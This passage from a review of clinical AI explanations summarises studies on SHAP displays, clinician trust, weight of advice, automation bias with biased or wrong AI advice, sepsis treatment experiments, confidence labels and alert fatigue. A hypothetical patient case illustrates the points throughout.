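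Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed 31 of these studies, which typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally raised trust and diagnostic confidence, but often added mental effort.

### Reading the reasons correctly

The best test of whether clinicians understand a sepsis tool's explanations comes from Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*. They showed 15 nurses and 15 physicians or other prescribers the tool's screen for real patients, with and without SHAP values, which show how much each input contributed to the score. Each clinician did eight assessments. They read the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 (98%), and in all 240 they reported that the values helped them understand how the software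 had reached its result.

The tool appears to be the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, where Watson and several co-authors have worked. Other co-authors are from Corewell Health, a hospital system in Michigan. Prenosis has an interest in showing that clinicians understand its product, although questions with right answers leave less room for bias than ratings do.

The meaning of the 98% depends on how hard the questions were. Mrs. Keller's list shows "lactate +10, heart rate +6", and almost anyone could tell which input raised the score more. Working out how far the predicted risk would fall if her lactate were normal is harder, because the answer is 14 points and the list shows 10. A doctor could answer the first kind of question correctly every time and still get the second wrong.

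Other studies found more confusion. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* describes a tool for patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The tool's developers concluded in 2022 that clinicians didn't understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals and found that some did not know what a SHAP value was.

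Part of the difficulty is the numbers. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a 2026 review, found that health professionals preferred whole-number percentages and were confused by decimals, negative values and outputs that didn't add up to 100%. SHAP values can have all three problems. Mrs. Keller's add up to 16, not 100 or her 20% risk, and an input that lowered her risk would have a minus sign. An alert could avoid most of this by listing the inputs in order, without numbers, under the headings "raised her risk" and "lowered her risk".

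*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested whether an explanation's wording and layout matter more than the method that produces it. Members of the public, standing in for patients, and medical students, standing in for clinicians, compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that removes one input at a time. They initially rated Occlusion-1 higher for comprehension and trust. Once the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was that Occlusion-1 written as text rated higher than SHAP drawn as a chart, so participants had mostly been responding to the text format.

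Format also matters when the reasons change over time, as they do on a ward. Another team built a model that predicts which intensive care patients will soon need a breathing tube, using seven hours of data on ten medical variables. They showed how its SHAP values changed over time in a force plot (which shows inputs pushing the risk up or down), a bar chart, and a heatmap (a grid of colored cells). On Prolific, an online survey platform, 206 clinicians answered factual questions about the displays and rated them. They judged the heatmap the most useful clinically and the closest to how they work. Those ratings may not hold on a ward, because the clinicians were at a computer with no patient waiting, and a heatmap of ten variables over seven hours has 70 cells to scan.

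### What clinicians prefer

All 30 of Watson and colleagues' participants preferred the screen with SHAP values to the same screen with less information. However, they gave up nothing by looking at the extra information, and a clinician with several patients waiting might choose differently.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation in an online survey of nurses and physicians from critical care and hospital medicine at two US academic health systems. Of the 62 who started the survey, 39 finished it, taking 48 minutes on average. Each participant saw five synthetic patients whom a deterioration model had flagged as high risk. For each patient, they first ranked the five inputs that seemed most important. Then they saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule, one at a time in random order,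 and could change their ranking after each.

They also rated their agreement with several statements, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), where +1 meant that they agreed somewhat.

| Average per explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
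| "It increased my trust in the predictions" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Inputs that changed place in the clinician's ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The statements in the table are paraphrases. Attribution came first on every measure, and Brown and colleagues recommend it as the main form of explanation. Its lead was modest, about a fifth of a point on a scale that spans four points. When participants rated each type again at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

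Attribution also had the advantage of showing more inputs. Attribution explanations listed the five inputs with the largest attributions, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule for the same patient, for an average of 5.6. The other two types listed 3.8 on average. Some clinicians may have been responding to this fuller picture of the patient.

The 23 people who gave up partway through may have liked explanations less than those who finished, which would make the ratings too favorable. Even among those who finished, most wanted short explanations. For attributions, 30 of 39 preferred the top few inputs to the full list, and for rules, 32 of 38 preferred a few conditions. Eighteen of the 39 wanted to see more than one type of explanation together.

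Physicians rated explanations as more important after using them, but nurses didn't. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians use explanations to work out a diagnosis or plan, while nurses follow protocols that explanations are unlikely to change. This is consistent with the Brisbane interviews, where nurses cared most about what they had to do at each score.

Haas and colleagues' interviews help explain these preferences. Participants looked at one real case from a planned system for monitoring heart failure patients at home, in which a skin patch would send blood measurements to a model. The model predicted the patient's risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, from seven measurements. Most participants preferred SHAP because they could read its chart at a glance. They valued the counterfactual because it suggested possible actions, but it needed careful limits before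 anyone could base treatment on it. They found the rules too superficial.

No method met every need, so Haas and colleagues propose a layered explanation: a quick overview with more detail for readers who want it. Mrs. Keller's alert could start with "Lactate and heart rate raised her risk." One tap could show the trend in both, and another could show what the score would have been with a different pulse. This would also suit clinicians who want reasons only when an alert surprises them. Haas and colleagues showed each explanation as a fixed image, so they haven't tested how many people would open the second layer.

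### What raises trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collected the questions they use, which range from "Do you trust the AI assistance?" to whether the application enhances people's trust, which is a leading question. A few studies measured behavior instead, such as how much people relied on the AI as its error rate changed.

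Brown and colleagues' participants agreed, on average, that explanations increased their trust, but they never rated the same prediction without one. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, a 2023 study that did make this comparison, found no significant change in satisfaction, trust or understanding when an explanation accompanied a recommendation. Most participants already had a positive view of the recommendation alone, which left less room for improvement. Participants who felt a strong need to know which inputs had contributed found the recommendation alone less helpful, so the average may not reflect a group that did want reasons.

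Explanations can also lower trust, sometimes for good reason. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of kidney and pregnancy care, clinicians became more confident in a diagnosis when they could open the AI's evidence and check it. They abruptly lost trust when they found an invented statement or an illogical reason, such as a risk attributed to a value of zero. When the AI disagreed with them, they learned from it only if its reasoning was clinically plausible. They also withheld trust when the decision depended on physical signs that the AI couldn't observe.

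The largest experiment, a randomized trial, tested explanations that cite evidence. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations for Oncology Decision Support* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), 356 clinicians rated their trust in AI recommendations for treating cancer, giving 7,476 ratings in total. Atomic fact-checking splits a recommendation into single claims and links each one to the guideline passage that supports it, so a doctor can check the claims one by one.

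The share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% with atomic fact-checking. The effect size was 0.94, measured as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical clinician who saw the checked claims reported more trust than about 83% of clinicians at baseline. More traditional ways of making the AI transparent had effects between 0.25 and 0.50, which correspond to about 60% and 69% on the same comparison.

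This is strong evidence that clinicians trust a recommendation more when they can check it claim by claim. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and shares six authors with the paper reporting this evidence, so an independent trial would be valuable. Trust is also appropriate only when the recommendation is correct. If clinicians trust two-thirds of the recommendations and only half are correct, some of that trust is misplaced.

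The result may not carry over fully to a risk alert. An oncologist asking about treatment usually knows that the patient has cancer, so a guideline can settle much of the question. For Mrs. Keller, the diagnosis is the uncertain part. Suppose an AI system recommends antibiotics and a scan because her bowel join is probably leaking. The software could split this into three claims:

- Patients with suspected abdominal sepsis need antibiotics. A guideline can support this.
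- A scan is a suitable test for a leak. A guideline can support this too.
- Her join is probably leaking. Only her record, an examination or a test can support this.

Two verified claims could make the third look safer than it is. A good display would mark the third claim as unverified or link it to the notes in her record that suggest a leak.

The way a system shows its sources also affects how easily a doctor can check them. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) describes UroBot, a urology chatbot that puts a reference in the text of its answer and previews the source passage. The doctor can compare the answer with the passage without opening the guideline.

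### Weight of advice

Someone can report trust in a system and still ignore it, so some researchers measure how far a decision moves. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, treated advice-taking as separate from trust and from the intention to use a system. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

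Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood before an operation, and the software advises six. The weight is 0 if the surgeon then orders two units, (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.5 if the surgeon orders four, and 1 if the surgeon orders six. The measure works only for numerical decisions, and it is undefined when the first decision already matches the advice.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. For each written case, they made a decision, saw the software's advice, and decided again. The advice came in three versions, with six cases for each: the result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation in words. The researchers varied the order of the versions so that practice wouldn't favor one of them.

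| What the clinician saw | Weight of advice | Trust (out of 40) | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.50 | 25.8 | 18.6 | 60.3 |
| Result and SHAP | 0.61 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 68.5 |
| Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation | 0.73 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 72.7 |

With these weights, a clinician whose first order was four units from the advice would move 2.0, 2.4 or 2.9 units toward it. Adding the clinical interpretation increased acceptance about as much as adding SHAP did. No version had the interpretation without SHAP, so the experiment can't show whether the interpretation alone would have worked as well as both together.

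Senior doctors were the most cautious when they saw only a result. Faculty gave it a weight of 0.34 and residents 0.51, but both groups gave it 0.73 when they saw the full explanation. In the emergency department, the weight rose from 0.43 to 0.83.

Surgical staff's trust score rose from 25.1 to 30.9, much like everyone else's, but their weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a change that could easily be due to chance. Trust and acceptance were correlated across all 63 clinicians, but a researcher who had only the surgical staff's trust scores would have expected a much larger change in their orders. Surgical staff may have firmer habits about ordering blood, or the group may have been too small to show an effect.

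### When more acceptance is an improvement

The blood experiment measured how far clinicians moved toward the advice. Whether moving was wise depends on how accurate the advice was compared with their own judgment. Suppose that a doctor's first order is typically off by one unit, that the advice has its own typical error, and that the two errors are unrelated and don't lean in one direction. If the doctor gives the advice a weight of w, the typical error of the final order is

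√(w² × advice error² + (1 − w)² × doctor's error²).

| Typical error of the advice | Best weight | Final error at a weight of 0.50 | Final error at a weight of 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 1 unit | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 2 units | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.48 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.73 improves the order if the advice is twice as accurate as the doctor, makes it slightly worse if the two are equally accurate, and makes it much worse if the advice is half as accurate as the doctor.

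The advice from a risk alert is usually either to act or not to act. In the Tufts example, 20 of 140 flagged patients had sepsis. Suppose doctors start antibiotics for half of the flagged patients, and a persuasive explanation raises that to three-quarters, both among patients with sepsis and among those without it. Five more patients with sepsis and 30 more without it then get antibiotics. Using the values from Mrs. Keller's table, where treating a patient with sepsis gains 60 and treating one without it loses 20, the explanation leads to a gain of 300 and a loss of 600.

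The same rise in acceptance would be an improvement if the alert asked only for a quick look. A quick look gains 49 for each septic patient and loses 1 for each of the others, so the explanation would gain 245 and lose 30. An explanation that just makes doctors accept more alerts, true or false, is therefore safer when the alert asks for something small than when it asks for something large. If the alert asks for antibiotics, the explanation has to raise acceptance mainly for true alerts. If doctors treated 15 of the 20 patients with sepsis and only 20 of the 120 without it, 43% of the treated patients would have sepsis, above the 25% threshold.

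To see whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong, researchers have to include wrong advice. An expert had confirmed that all five of Brown and colleagues' patients would look high-risk, so the clinicians had little reason to reject an alert. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors with both right and wrong predictions. Ten doctors in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients and saw a prediction of whether each patient needed hospital care. The predictions came with explanations from SHAP, from a Bayesian network (a model built to be readable) and from AraucanaXAI, which produces if-then rules. Five of the ten predictions each doctor saw were wrong, and the doctors knew that some would be.

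The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Only 50 of the 100 reviews involved a correct prediction, so the doctors must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. They also liked the explanations, and preferred SHAP for its simplicity.

Bergomi and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people follow a machine when their own judgment or the evidence should have prevailed. Some details of the study may have inflated the figure. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable. Each doctor also saw the correct predictions first, which could have built trust before the errors appeared. No group saw the predictions without explanations, so the doctors might have agreed just as often without them. But wrong advice can harm even trained clinicians' reasoning.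 NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training could consult a chatbot about written cases. Those whose chatbot gave deliberately flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

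## Whether explanations lead to better decisions, from experiments

Explanations can make clinicians accept more of an AI system's advice without improving their decisions. Several experiments test for this by varying whether the advice is correct and whether it comes with an explanation, then counting correct decisions. The main concern is automation bias, or over-reliance on the AI.

### Standard and biased predictions

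*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply the body with enough oxygen. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

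Of the 457 clinicians, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps, which color the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction. Some predictions came from standard models and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased to favor a particular diagnosis in patients with features such as old age or high body weight.

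| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The quality of the model affected clinicians' accuracy far more than the explanation did. Their accuracy was about 14 points lower with a biased model than with a standard one. Adding heat maps to the biased model raised accuracy by roughly two points, which could easily be due to chance. The heat maps did little to expose the bias, even though they could show that the model was responding to parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis.

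The losses from bad predictions were also larger than the gains from good ones. On these figures, a hospital using the AI without explanations would benefit overall only if at least 80% of its predictions were of the standard kind. With explanations, the break-even point is about 67%, but that improvement depends on the same uncertain differences.

According to The Hospitalist, the survey ran between April 2022 and January 2023, so its models date from that period. Current models are more accurate and can give explanations in sentences. Clinicians will therefore see bad predictions less often, but the greater accuracy doesn't protect them from the ones they do see.

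### Heat maps, similar images and written reasons

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting a prediction about a skin image. One showed only the prediction and the model's confidence. The others added a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons from a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, but the paragraphs came from GPT-4V, a 2023 model.

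In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous. The AI was right about ten of each person's 12 images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's output.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
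| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons look best in the last column only because the AI was usually right. When it was wrong, they harmed decisions the most. Each step down the table makes the advice more persuasive but doesn't help people tell good advice from bad.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a disease from a photograph. Alone, they put the correct diagnosis first for 11.5% of images. The AI with its confidence raised that by about 26 percentage points, and the AI with written reasons raised it by about 18. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best when the AI gave no explanation. The eight-point gap could be due to chance, so that ordering is suggestive at most.

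Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to medical expertise. Medical students doing the same task followed the AI more than the physicians did, which supports this explanation. But the physicians' accuracy was low to begin with, and someone who would have missed the diagnosis anyway can't do worse after seeing a wrong prediction, so the result is weak evidence that doctors can resist bad advice on problems they normally solve.

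Other experiments suggest that clinicians often can't tell from an explanation when the AI is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with correct or incorrect AI advice. Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and adding heat maps reduced it, possibly because practitioners noticed when the text and the picture didn't match. The Italian doctors in the previous section's COVID-19 study also accepted most of the wrong predictions they saw.

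### Clinicians who respond differently

Averages can hide large differences between individuals. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images in three stages, first alone, then with an AI model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the scan with parts of the model's training images.

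The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when participants saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation. The second improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and practice could also account for it, since everyone saw the explanations last. Some participants did worse with explanations than without. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterward, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%.

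Nicolson and colleagues measured whether people relied on the model when its estimate was closer to the truth than their own. Participants relied on it appropriately in 66% of cases without explanations and 69% with them, which is no clear change. Their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly. Neither age, experience nor attitude to AI predicted who would benefit. But people who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, so a hospital might learn something useful by letting staff try explanations and then switch them off.

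With explanations, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by accepting its estimates. The problem in the biased-AI experiment was the opposite, so hospitals can't set a general goal of making staff more or less trusting.

The kidney and pregnancy care study from the previous section, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a fuller set of explanations. Its 16 clinicians could follow a patient's risk over time, see the factors behind it, and read a language model's summary. Eight kidney specialists and trainees each assessed five patients with the tool and five with an ordinary summary of the record. They judged 29 of 40 patients correctly with the tool and 25 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

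The senior clinicians among the eight went from 14 correct out of 25 to 20, while the juniors went from 11 out of 15 to nine. These numbers are tiny, but screen recordings suggest a possible reason. Seniors checked individual points on the risk curve about three times as often as juniors and took slightly longer with the tool than without it, while juniors took about a third less time. The tool may have helped the juniors reach the same answer faster, or it may have led them to stop looking too early.

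### Advice about treating sepsis

Experiments on sepsis treatment are closer to Mrs. Keller's case, because the participants are doctors who treat patients like her and the explanations use the same kind of data. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for written cases. For each case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or that recommendation with a feature attribution.

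Compared with the doses of doctors who had no advice, AI advice changed fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml with one. Vasopressor doses changed by the same amount with or without the explanation. In the blood-ordering experiment described earlier, however, SHAP values increased the weight doctors gave to advice. That experiment compared each doctor's decisions before and after the advice, which can detect smaller effects than comparing doctors whose habits already differ widely.

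Nagendran and colleagues also found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how closely they followed the advice that came with them. Several doctors thought the listed factors made no physiological sense. The study can't show whether the AI improved anyone's prescriptions, because nobody knows the ideal dose for these patients.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while working through four sepsis cases. The researchers chose cases where the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done. Participants matched the recommendation 33% of the time without seeing it and about 42% of the time when they saw it, whether or not it came with an explanation. Explanations did make the AI seem more useful and made clinicians more confident.

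The think-aloud recordings show why agreement is a crude measure. Seven clinicians ignored the AI in every decision, two accepted at least part of its advice every time, and three either followed it completely or made the decision themselves. The other 12 adjusted or delayed what it recommended. They might accept the vasopressor but add fluids, or agree with the plan but wait two hours to see whether it was necessary.

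In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), 38 intensive care physicians treated simulated sepsis patients. Each physician entered a mock hospital room, examined a mannequin, read the charts and chose doses. The physician then saw an AI recommendation that the researchers had written. Of the six recommendations each physician received, four were safe and two were unsafe because the dose was far too high or too low.

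Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. They would either stop or ask for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. Explanations seem to have played little part. Eye-tracking glasses showed that physicians looked longer at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look longer at the explanation or look back at the patient's chart or monitor more.

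The errors were easier to catch because the doses were extreme, the physicians had already written down their own, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI on live patients. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that doctors who piloted the cases agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe ratings, but real mistakes will often be harder to classify.

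### Improving on weak advice

The most recent sepsis experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), tested ways to present a proposed action. It gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. The AI performed well on past patients overall but worse on complex ones, so much of its advice in these cases was poor.

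| What physicians saw | Best treatment if they always followed the AI | Best treatment they actually chose |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Physicians did best with a single recommendation, and clearly better than with options to avoid, although the researchers had expected the less directive formats to protect them from poor advice. Physicians given a single recommendation also did better than those without AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Even advice that was much worse than the physicians' own judgment did not make their decisions worse.

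Sivaraman and colleagues explain this by looking at how close each choice was to the AI's plan. When a single recommendation was poor, physicians tended to use it as a starting point and choose a neighboring plan, for example with slightly more fluid or slightly less vasopressor, and those plans were often good. Some physicians also wrote that the recommendation made them think harder about the patient. But physicians who saw the recommendation chose that exact treatment in 27% of cases, against 8% for those who hadn't seen it, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

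Directive advice did more harm than descriptive flags in an experiment on mental health emergencies, where participants chose between sending medical help and sending police. *Just Following AI Orders* reports that clinicians and non-experts made unbiased decisions on their own, but called the police more often for African American people when a biased algorithm recommended it. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the same information appeared as a descriptive flag.

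The two results are consistent if what matters is whether a person can adjust the advice. A physician can give half the recommended dose of fluid, but sending a police officer is a yes-or-no choice. Starting antibiotics for Mrs. Keller is also mostly a yes-or-no choice, so an alert that recommends them leaves her doctor little room to adjust. An alert that flags her risk and recommends an examination leaves more room, because the findings can still change the plan.

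### What a confidence figure changes

None of these experiments compared the same prediction with and without a confidence figure, so they can't show the effect of the figure alone. In Xu and colleagues' study, every version included the model's prediction and its confidence. Physicians did well with the version that had nothing more, but this shows only that further explanation didn't help them more. Nagendran and colleagues gave doctors a dose with no range around it, and suggest that an estimate of certainty might have changed how closely doctors followed it.

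Showing the system's confidence can also confuse clinicians. A physician in the 2026 sepsis experiment who was shown several options wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The confidence figures may have been accurate, since two treatments can be about equally good, but they didn't help the physician choose.

A confidence label improves decisions only if it appears more often on correct alerts than on false ones and the difference is large enough to move a patient's risk across a threshold for action. Suppose a system marks 80% of true alerts and 50% of false alerts as "high confidence" and the rest as "low confidence." If we start from the Tufts figure, Mrs. Keller's probability of sepsis is 14.5%.

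| | Before the label | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the alert arrives | 14.5% | 21% | 6% |
| After finding a rigid abdomen | 46% | 58% | 25% |

The confidence label makes no difference to what the doctor should do when the alert arrives. Even with a low-confidence alert, the patient's risk is well above the 2% that justifies examining her, and with a high-confidence alert it is still below the 25% that justifies antibiotics. After the doctor finds a rigid abdomen, the label could determine whether to request an intensive care bed, which makes sense above 50%. This assumes that the label and the abdomen are independent evidence. Confidence may therefore be more useful on a detail screen that the doctor opens after the examination than in the first line of the alert.

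A confidence label can do harm if staff treat "low confidence" as permission to skip checking the patient. It can also mislead them if the model is confident but wrong, as a biased model may be.

Explanations also affect how confident clinicians feel. Nicolson and colleagues' participants became more confident without clearly becoming more accurate, as did the clinicians in the kidney and pregnancy studies. In an encouraging exception, Xu and colleagues found that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when the AI gave written reasons than when they had no AI. Doctors whose confidence matches their accuracy can better tell when to ask for help.

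### Why an explanation can miss an error

A wrong prediction can come with convincing reasons. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma. The language model then justified the diagnosis by matching the mole's uneven shape and color to the usual signs of cancer, and each feature was at least partly there. Similarly, Mrs. Keller's heart rate would fit sepsis even if the missed beta-blocker had caused it.

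Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how written explanations affect radiology diagnoses, and argue that the explanations can help physicians understand and verify the reasoning behind a suggestion. An explanation can do this only when it points to something outside the score that the doctor can check, such as the held beta-blocker.

Checking an explanation also takes effort, and physicians in the simulation didn't put more effort into it when the advice was unsafe. Clinicians in the 2023 sepsis study rated cases as harder when they saw alternative treatments with the AI's advice than when they saw no AI. One of them had assumed a recommendation was based on a pressure measurement near the heart, found a kidney test on the list instead, and spent time trying to guess why. A doctor with other patients waiting might reasonably ignore the list.

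Clinicians can recognize a wrong reason for an AI's prediction only if they know what a right one would look like. A hospital doctor may not know which part of an X-ray a model should use, and sonographers rarely estimate fetal age by eye. Xu, quoted by Zewe, says a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion.

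That suggests asking clinicians for their own view before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested both orders. Final accuracy was about the same, but seeing the AI's view first tended to produce more people who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians with written reasons, their share was 19 percentage points higher. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, suggest helping clinicians verify the AI's output directly instead of explaining how the AI reached it.

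An alert has to appear before the doctor gives an opinion, because its purpose is to make the doctor think about a patient they may not have been considering, but its reasons can be shown later. Mrs. Keller's alert could first prompt the nurse to record what has changed since the morning, so that her pallor, pain and refusal to walk would be on record before anyone saw a list headed "lactate". If a single reading set off the alert, though, the nurse should see it at once, because checking for a mistyped pulse takes a minute and requires no understanding of the model.

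### From a written case to a ward

The most important difference between these experiments and a hospital alert may be how often the AI is right. It was right for about 80% of the images in Xu and colleagues' experiments, while only about one alert in seven is right at Tufts. If members of the public had responded in the same way to an AI that was right one time in seven, seeing only the AI's confidence would have lowered their accuracy by about 11 points. Written reasons, the most helpful format in the experiments, would have done the most harm, lowering accuracy by about 16 points.

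That calculation exaggerates the danger to clinicians, because people would soon stop trusting an AI that was usually wrong about moles. Clinicians expect most alerts to be false, and an alert that only prompts a check isn't bad advice just because the patient turns out to be well. The risk is greatest when a persuasive explanation makes a prompt to check look like a diagnosis.

The type of explanation also affects how well the results apply to risk alerts. Findings about heat maps carry over least, because a nurse can't remeasure a pixel the way they can a blood pressure. Nagendran and colleagues' result carries over better, because the doctors, the disease and the feature attributions all resemble those involved in a sepsis alert. However, their doctors were choosing doses for patients they already knew had sepsis, whereas an alert comes earlier, when the doctor is still deciding whether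 anything is wrong.

Another limit of written cases, or vignettes, is that participants can't examine the patient. In the 2023 sepsis study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, they would raise the patient's legs and use ultrasound to see how the circulation responded. Without that option, participants have to rely on the AI or on their first impression, so vignettes probably overstate how often doctors would act on bad advice at the bedside. They are a better guide to how doctors decide by phone, without seeing the patient.

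The experiments also make clinicians look more careful than they would be on a ward. Physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case, and doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment took about 80. A doctor on a ward might spend as long on an alert, but the participants had no other patients to look after and knew that researchers were studying their decisions. They also saw the AI only a handful of times in one sitting, so they had no chance to get used to it and either learn its weaknesses or stop reading it.

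These designs don't test for another form of automation bias, in which clinicians make mistakes because the system gave no warning. The Brisbane staff, for example, held off calling for help because of a low score. An experiment on alerts would need to include patients whom the model missed, show no alert for them, and count how often clinicians still recognized that they were ill. It could then test whether clinicians recognized more of these patients when the patient list carried a note such as "this alert misses about four in ten cases of sepsis".

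## How alert fatigue arises, from alert records and staff reports

Doctors on a ward may see the same alert for years, unlike participants in an experiment. Hospital software records each alert and whether the clinician accepted it or overrode it (dismissed it without doing what it proposed). Surveys and interviews add what the records leave out, such as whether the clinician read the alert.

### Overload and desensitization

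Alert fatigue could arise from overload, when a clinician gets more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort. It could also arise from desensitization, when a clinician sees the same alert so often that they stop reacting to it, even on a quiet day. Showing fewer alerts at once would relieve overload, while desensitization might call for retiring or redesigning old alerts.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both ideas on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between 2010 and mid-2013, the clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, for example about vaccines, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

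The records fit overload better. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Suppose a doctor accepts 20% of reminders when three appear at each visit. With four reminders the rate falls to 14%, and with five to about 10%. The doctor then acts on 0.60 reminders per visit with three, 0.56 with four and 0.49 with five, so adding reminders reduces the number acted on. This assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, which a comparison between clinicians can't prove. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which goes against overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that patients on many medicines explain this result.

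Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept alerts. But a yearly total doesn't measure how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared.

About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, and 52% when they had accepted it. Habit could explain this difference, but so could patients who had refused the vaccine and still didn't want it.

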